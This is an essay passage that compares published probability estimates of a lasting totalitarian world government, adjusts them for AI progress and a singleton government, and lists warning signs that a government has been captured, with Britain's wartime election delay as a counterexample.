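Caplan put the chance of a lasting totalitarian world government arising within the next thousand years at 5%. His estimate, as quoted in 80,000 Hours' *Risks of stable totalitarianism*, drops to 0.1% if the number of independent countries does not fall in that time and rises to 25% if it falls to one. These figures imply that he gave the world at most about a 20% chance of coming under one government.

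He therefore thought a single world government would probably not become a lasting tyranny, but would be 250 times as likely to become one as a world with at least as many countries as now. On Econlib, he warned that exaggerated fears of other catastrophes could become an excuse to create such a government, though he said he had never lost a night's sleep over it.

Somin, writing on The Volokh Conspiracy, guesses that even under a world government, the chance of global totalitarianism within the next century or two would be far below 50%.

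80,000 Hours multiplies three guesses about roughly the next century:

- a 25% chance that technology will make it possible for a ruler to entrench a regime;
- a 25% chance that someone will try;
- a 5% chance that they will gain a decisive advantage over their rivals and succeed.

The result is about 0.3%. Spreading Caplan's 5% evenly over ten centuries gives about 0.5% a century, which is surprisingly close. But both figures are guesses, and they are estimates of different things, since 80,000 Hours includes regimes that dominate only a substantial part of the world.

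The 80,000 Hours calculation dates from about 2024, and AI has advanced quickly since. This mainly affects the first guess, and even if entrenchment were certain to become possible, the total would rise only to 1.25%. The third guess matters more here, because 80,000 Hours made it low partly on the expectation that the rest of the world would resist, and under a singleton there would be no outside powers to do so. If someone who captured a singleton's government had a 50% chance of entrenching their rule, the same multiplication would give about 3%.

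### Signs of capture

Citizens may not be able to see who commands the armed forces or what instructions the machines have received. They could still notice some changes:

- Leaders postpone an election, or rewrite its rules shortly before it takes place.
- The government never loses an important court case, or ignores the ruling when it does.
- Officials keep renewing emergency powers without offering new evidence of an emergency.
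- Seats on the body that authorises force stay empty, or one faction fills most of them.
- Inspectors whose job is to find weapons start asking about political meetings.
- People need a reason to move to another region, and regions stop publishing results that would embarrass the centre.

Any one of these can have an innocent explanation. Britain held no general election between 1935 and 1945, because parliament kept extending its own term during the war. It then held one within two months of victory in Europe, and Winston Churchill left office when he lost.
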